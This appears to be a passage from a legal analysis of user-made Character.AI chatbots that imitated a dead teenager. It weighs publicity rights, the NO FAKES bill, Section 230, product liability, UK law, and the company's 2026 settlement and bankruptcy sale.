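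In *Almeida v. Amazon* (2006), a federal appeals court rejected a claim under the same statute by a woman whose childhood photograph was on the cover of a book that Amazon sold. The court reasoned that showing a book's cover is an ordinary part of selling it. Character Technologies could similarly argue that showing a profile picture is an ordinary part of offering a chatbot. A court might still treat a chatbot differently because the imitation of Setzer was itself what was being offered, but Garcia would have been asking the court to go further than earlier decisions.

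Florida's judge-made law is unlikely to give Setzer's parents a claim either. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Florida* concludes that the state probably recognises a right of publicity apart from the statute, but the law firm Romano Law says this right does not protect the dead. California, where the company is based, includes parents in its statute if the dead person left no spouse, children or grandchildren. But courts have usually applied the law of the state where the person lived, which for Setzer was Florida.

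Copyright might have been more useful for getting the chatbots taken down. A photographer normally owns the copyright to a picture, so if one of Setzer's parents took the one of him, that parent could have demanded its removal. Nobody has reported who took it, and a copyright claim would not have covered his name or the jokes about him.

### What the NO FAKES bill would add

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create a national right over realistic digital copies of a person's voice or appearance. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, a few weeks after the Setzer chatbots came down, and Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

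Under the 2025 text, the right would pass to a person's heirs, who could include parents. It would last ten years after death, and the heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they showed that they had been making authorised public use of the likeness. An actor's estate could show this fairly easily, but the family of a private teenager usually could not, so their right would end after ten years.

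The bill would have covered only part of what Garcia found. It defines a digital replica as a newly created, highly realistic, computer-generated representation of someone's voice or visual likeness. An ordinary photograph of Setzer or text written in his name would not meet this definition, but a cloned voice would. The lawyers' unproven claim about his voice therefore matters much more under this bill than under existing Florida law.

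The bill would also generally protect platforms that remove a replica promptly after receiving notice. Character Technologies removed the Setzer chatbots quickly, so it might well have escaped liability. The bill would strengthen families' right to have an imitation removed, but they would still have to find it first.

### Whether Section 230 protects the company

Section 230 covers only content that somebody else provides, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as its provider. The law could therefore protect the company for some parts of a chatbot but not others.

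The company's case is strongest for the profiles, because users supplied the names, pictures and text, including the "tribute". Displaying this material is much like hosting a cruel page on a social network, which Section 230 clearly covers. Section 230 also protects companies that fail to find or remove such material. Garcia's complaint that the company did not enforce its own rules would therefore face the same defense, even if the company could easily have blocked her son's name.

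But the company's own model writes the replies, so Garcia could have argued that the company was at least partly responsible for creating them and could not attribute them to someone else. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it should not cover AI-generated text.

The company could argue that its model works from other people's material: the creator's description, the visitor's question and the text it was trained on. Courts have often protected services that process users' content with neutral tools. That argument works better for a search engine that displays an extract from a web page than for a program that composes a new sentence, so the case against immunity seems stronger for the chatbots' replies. The chat starters would also be hard to attribute to users if, as seems likely, the company's software produced them. A cloned voice would be a mixed case,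 because the user would supply the recording and the platform would generate the new speech.

For the Setzer chatbots, this division favours the company, because users probably wrote the most hurtful material. The reply that Jain remembered is more troubling, but she did not say that it injured anyone, and a claim requires a legal wrong even where immunity does not apply.

Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property, so it does not block federal copyright claims. Courts disagree about whether the exception includes state rights of publicity, and the judges in *Almeida* left the question open. The answer would matter to a family in a state with a broader likeness law than Florida's.

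Section 230 does not protect the people who created the chatbots from responsibility for their own words. Garcia could have tried to sue them for intentionally causing her emotional distress. She would have had to prove that their conduct was outrageous, and a court might have asked whether they meant to reach her at all. She would also have had to identify them, probably through a court order for the company's records. If they turned out to be teenagers, she might not have wanted to continue.

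### Product liability and free speech

Garcia's lawsuit avoided much of the argument about Section 230 by treating Character.AI as a defective product. The defendants did not rely on it when they asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case, so her order of May 2025 did not decide how Section 230 applies to chatbots.

Conway allowed the main product liability claims to continue. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app's design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas and expressions in its conversations. She also let claims proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of part of the product, but dismissed Garcia's claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

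Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' First Amendment right to receive information. But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify.

In her order, Conway decided only whether the case could continue, and made no finding that the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. Jain, speaking for Garcia, took the order as a message that technology companies must build safeguards into products before launching them, which was a fair description of what Garcia's side had gained.

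The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, criticised the order, arguing that the First Amendment protects AI-generated text as it does expression in older media, and that people keep their right to receive ideas when a program helps to produce them. FIRE has a point that if courts don't treat such text as speech, governments could restrict chatbots because officials dislike their output. Still, recognising the output as speech would not automatically defeat every claim about design, and a rule against uploading a stranger's face need not depend on the chatbot's output.

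The company asked for permission to appeal immediately. It warned in June that the order could affect millions of Americans' access to information, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). The parties settled before any appeals court ruled on the question.

Conway's distinction would only partly help a claim over the Setzer chatbots. A lawyer could call the missing safeguards design defects, since the app let a user publish a dead boy's name and photograph without proof of permission and let minors talk to the resulting chatbot. That argument concerns the platform's own choices rather than anything a character said. But product liability usually compensates people for physical injuries, and Garcia's injury was distress at finding the chatbots. Florida also generally requires a physical impact or symptom before someone can recover damages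 for distress caused by negligence. A vulnerable teenager harmed after talking to one of the chatbots would have had a much stronger case, but nobody has reported such harm.

### How UK law would treat them

Britain regulates such chatbots under the Online Safety Act. In November 2024, shortly after The Telegraph found chatbots of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, the communications regulator Ofcom published an open letter explaining how the Act applied. The letter mentioned chatbots imitating dead children and the death of an American teenager who had become attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*.

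Ofcom said that the Act covers services where users can make chatbots and share them with other users, and that everything these chatbots produce, including their replies, counts as user-generated content. Classifying the replies this way would help the company claim immunity in the US, but in the UK it brings them under the Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and from content harmful to children. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

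The letter did not make it illegal to imitate a dead person. A chatbot that encouraged suicide would clearly fall within the Act, but one that only had Setzer's name and talked about superpowers might not. The Act gives relatives no right to sue for damages. Its duties to protect children from harmful material took effect only in July 2025, after the Setzer chatbots were gone.

In February 2026, the British government announced plans to extend the duties on illegal content to AI chatbots outside the Act. The plans addressed a different gap, since Ofcom already considered the Act to cover shared, user-made chatbots.

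### The settlement and the bankruptcy

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others on undisclosed terms. Companies often ask people who settle to promise not to bring related claims, so Garcia may have given up any right to sue over the chatbots that imitated her son, as well as over his death.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued the company on 8 January, in the first state lawsuit over harm from chatbots. State consumer protection law may suit impersonation chatbots better than a private lawsuit does, because an attorney general does not need to inherit the rights to anyone's likeness. The attorney general could argue that a company misled the public if it advertised rules and moderation that it did not properly apply. It is unclear whether any state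 would have brought such a case over the Setzer chatbots.

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits and usually lets a buyer take the assets without the seller's old debts. A family with a claim over an earlier chatbot would therefore probably have to compete with other creditors for the money from the sale.

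Two days after the filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they expected of any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, counts nine conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) gives the fullest list:

- age checks that do not rely only on the birth date a user enters
- limits on minors' open-ended chats
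- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in a crisis
- a privacy programme
- advertising opt-outs that work across devices
- limits on training models with users' chats
- a chance for users to delete their data before a sale
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human

None of these conditions covers chatbots of real people. The closest, on professionals, concerns false qualifications and would leave up a character that claimed to be a particular dead teenager. The right to delete data belongs to users, so it would not obviously let a parent remove a photograph that a stranger uploaded. The Illinois Attorney General mentions "celebrity personas" when describing the platform but does not ask for their removal.

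The conditions were not binding either. The company's standard sale contract, filed on 5 November, contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The states then focused on users' private conversations. Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed transfer of personal data (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). By late November, the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, including Florida's (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

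The states' objection went beyond privacy. They argued that the platform could not change hands without the safeguards in state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws, as Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. That argument could give the court a reason to impose rules on the buyer, though the states cited the safety and privacy of users, not of the people whom characters imitate.

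Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before Character Technologies selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million. The judge approved it as the opening bidder on condition that Character Technologies reveal its backer, which was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration that brought the total above $32 million. Disney, whose characters the platform had removed a year earlier, won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's technology with a separate $20 million bid.

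As of 5 December 2026, neither sale was final. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the court hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month. The company says the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer, but other users will keep their characters. Any impersonation chatbots that adults have made will also move to the new owner unless the company or the buyer removes them first.
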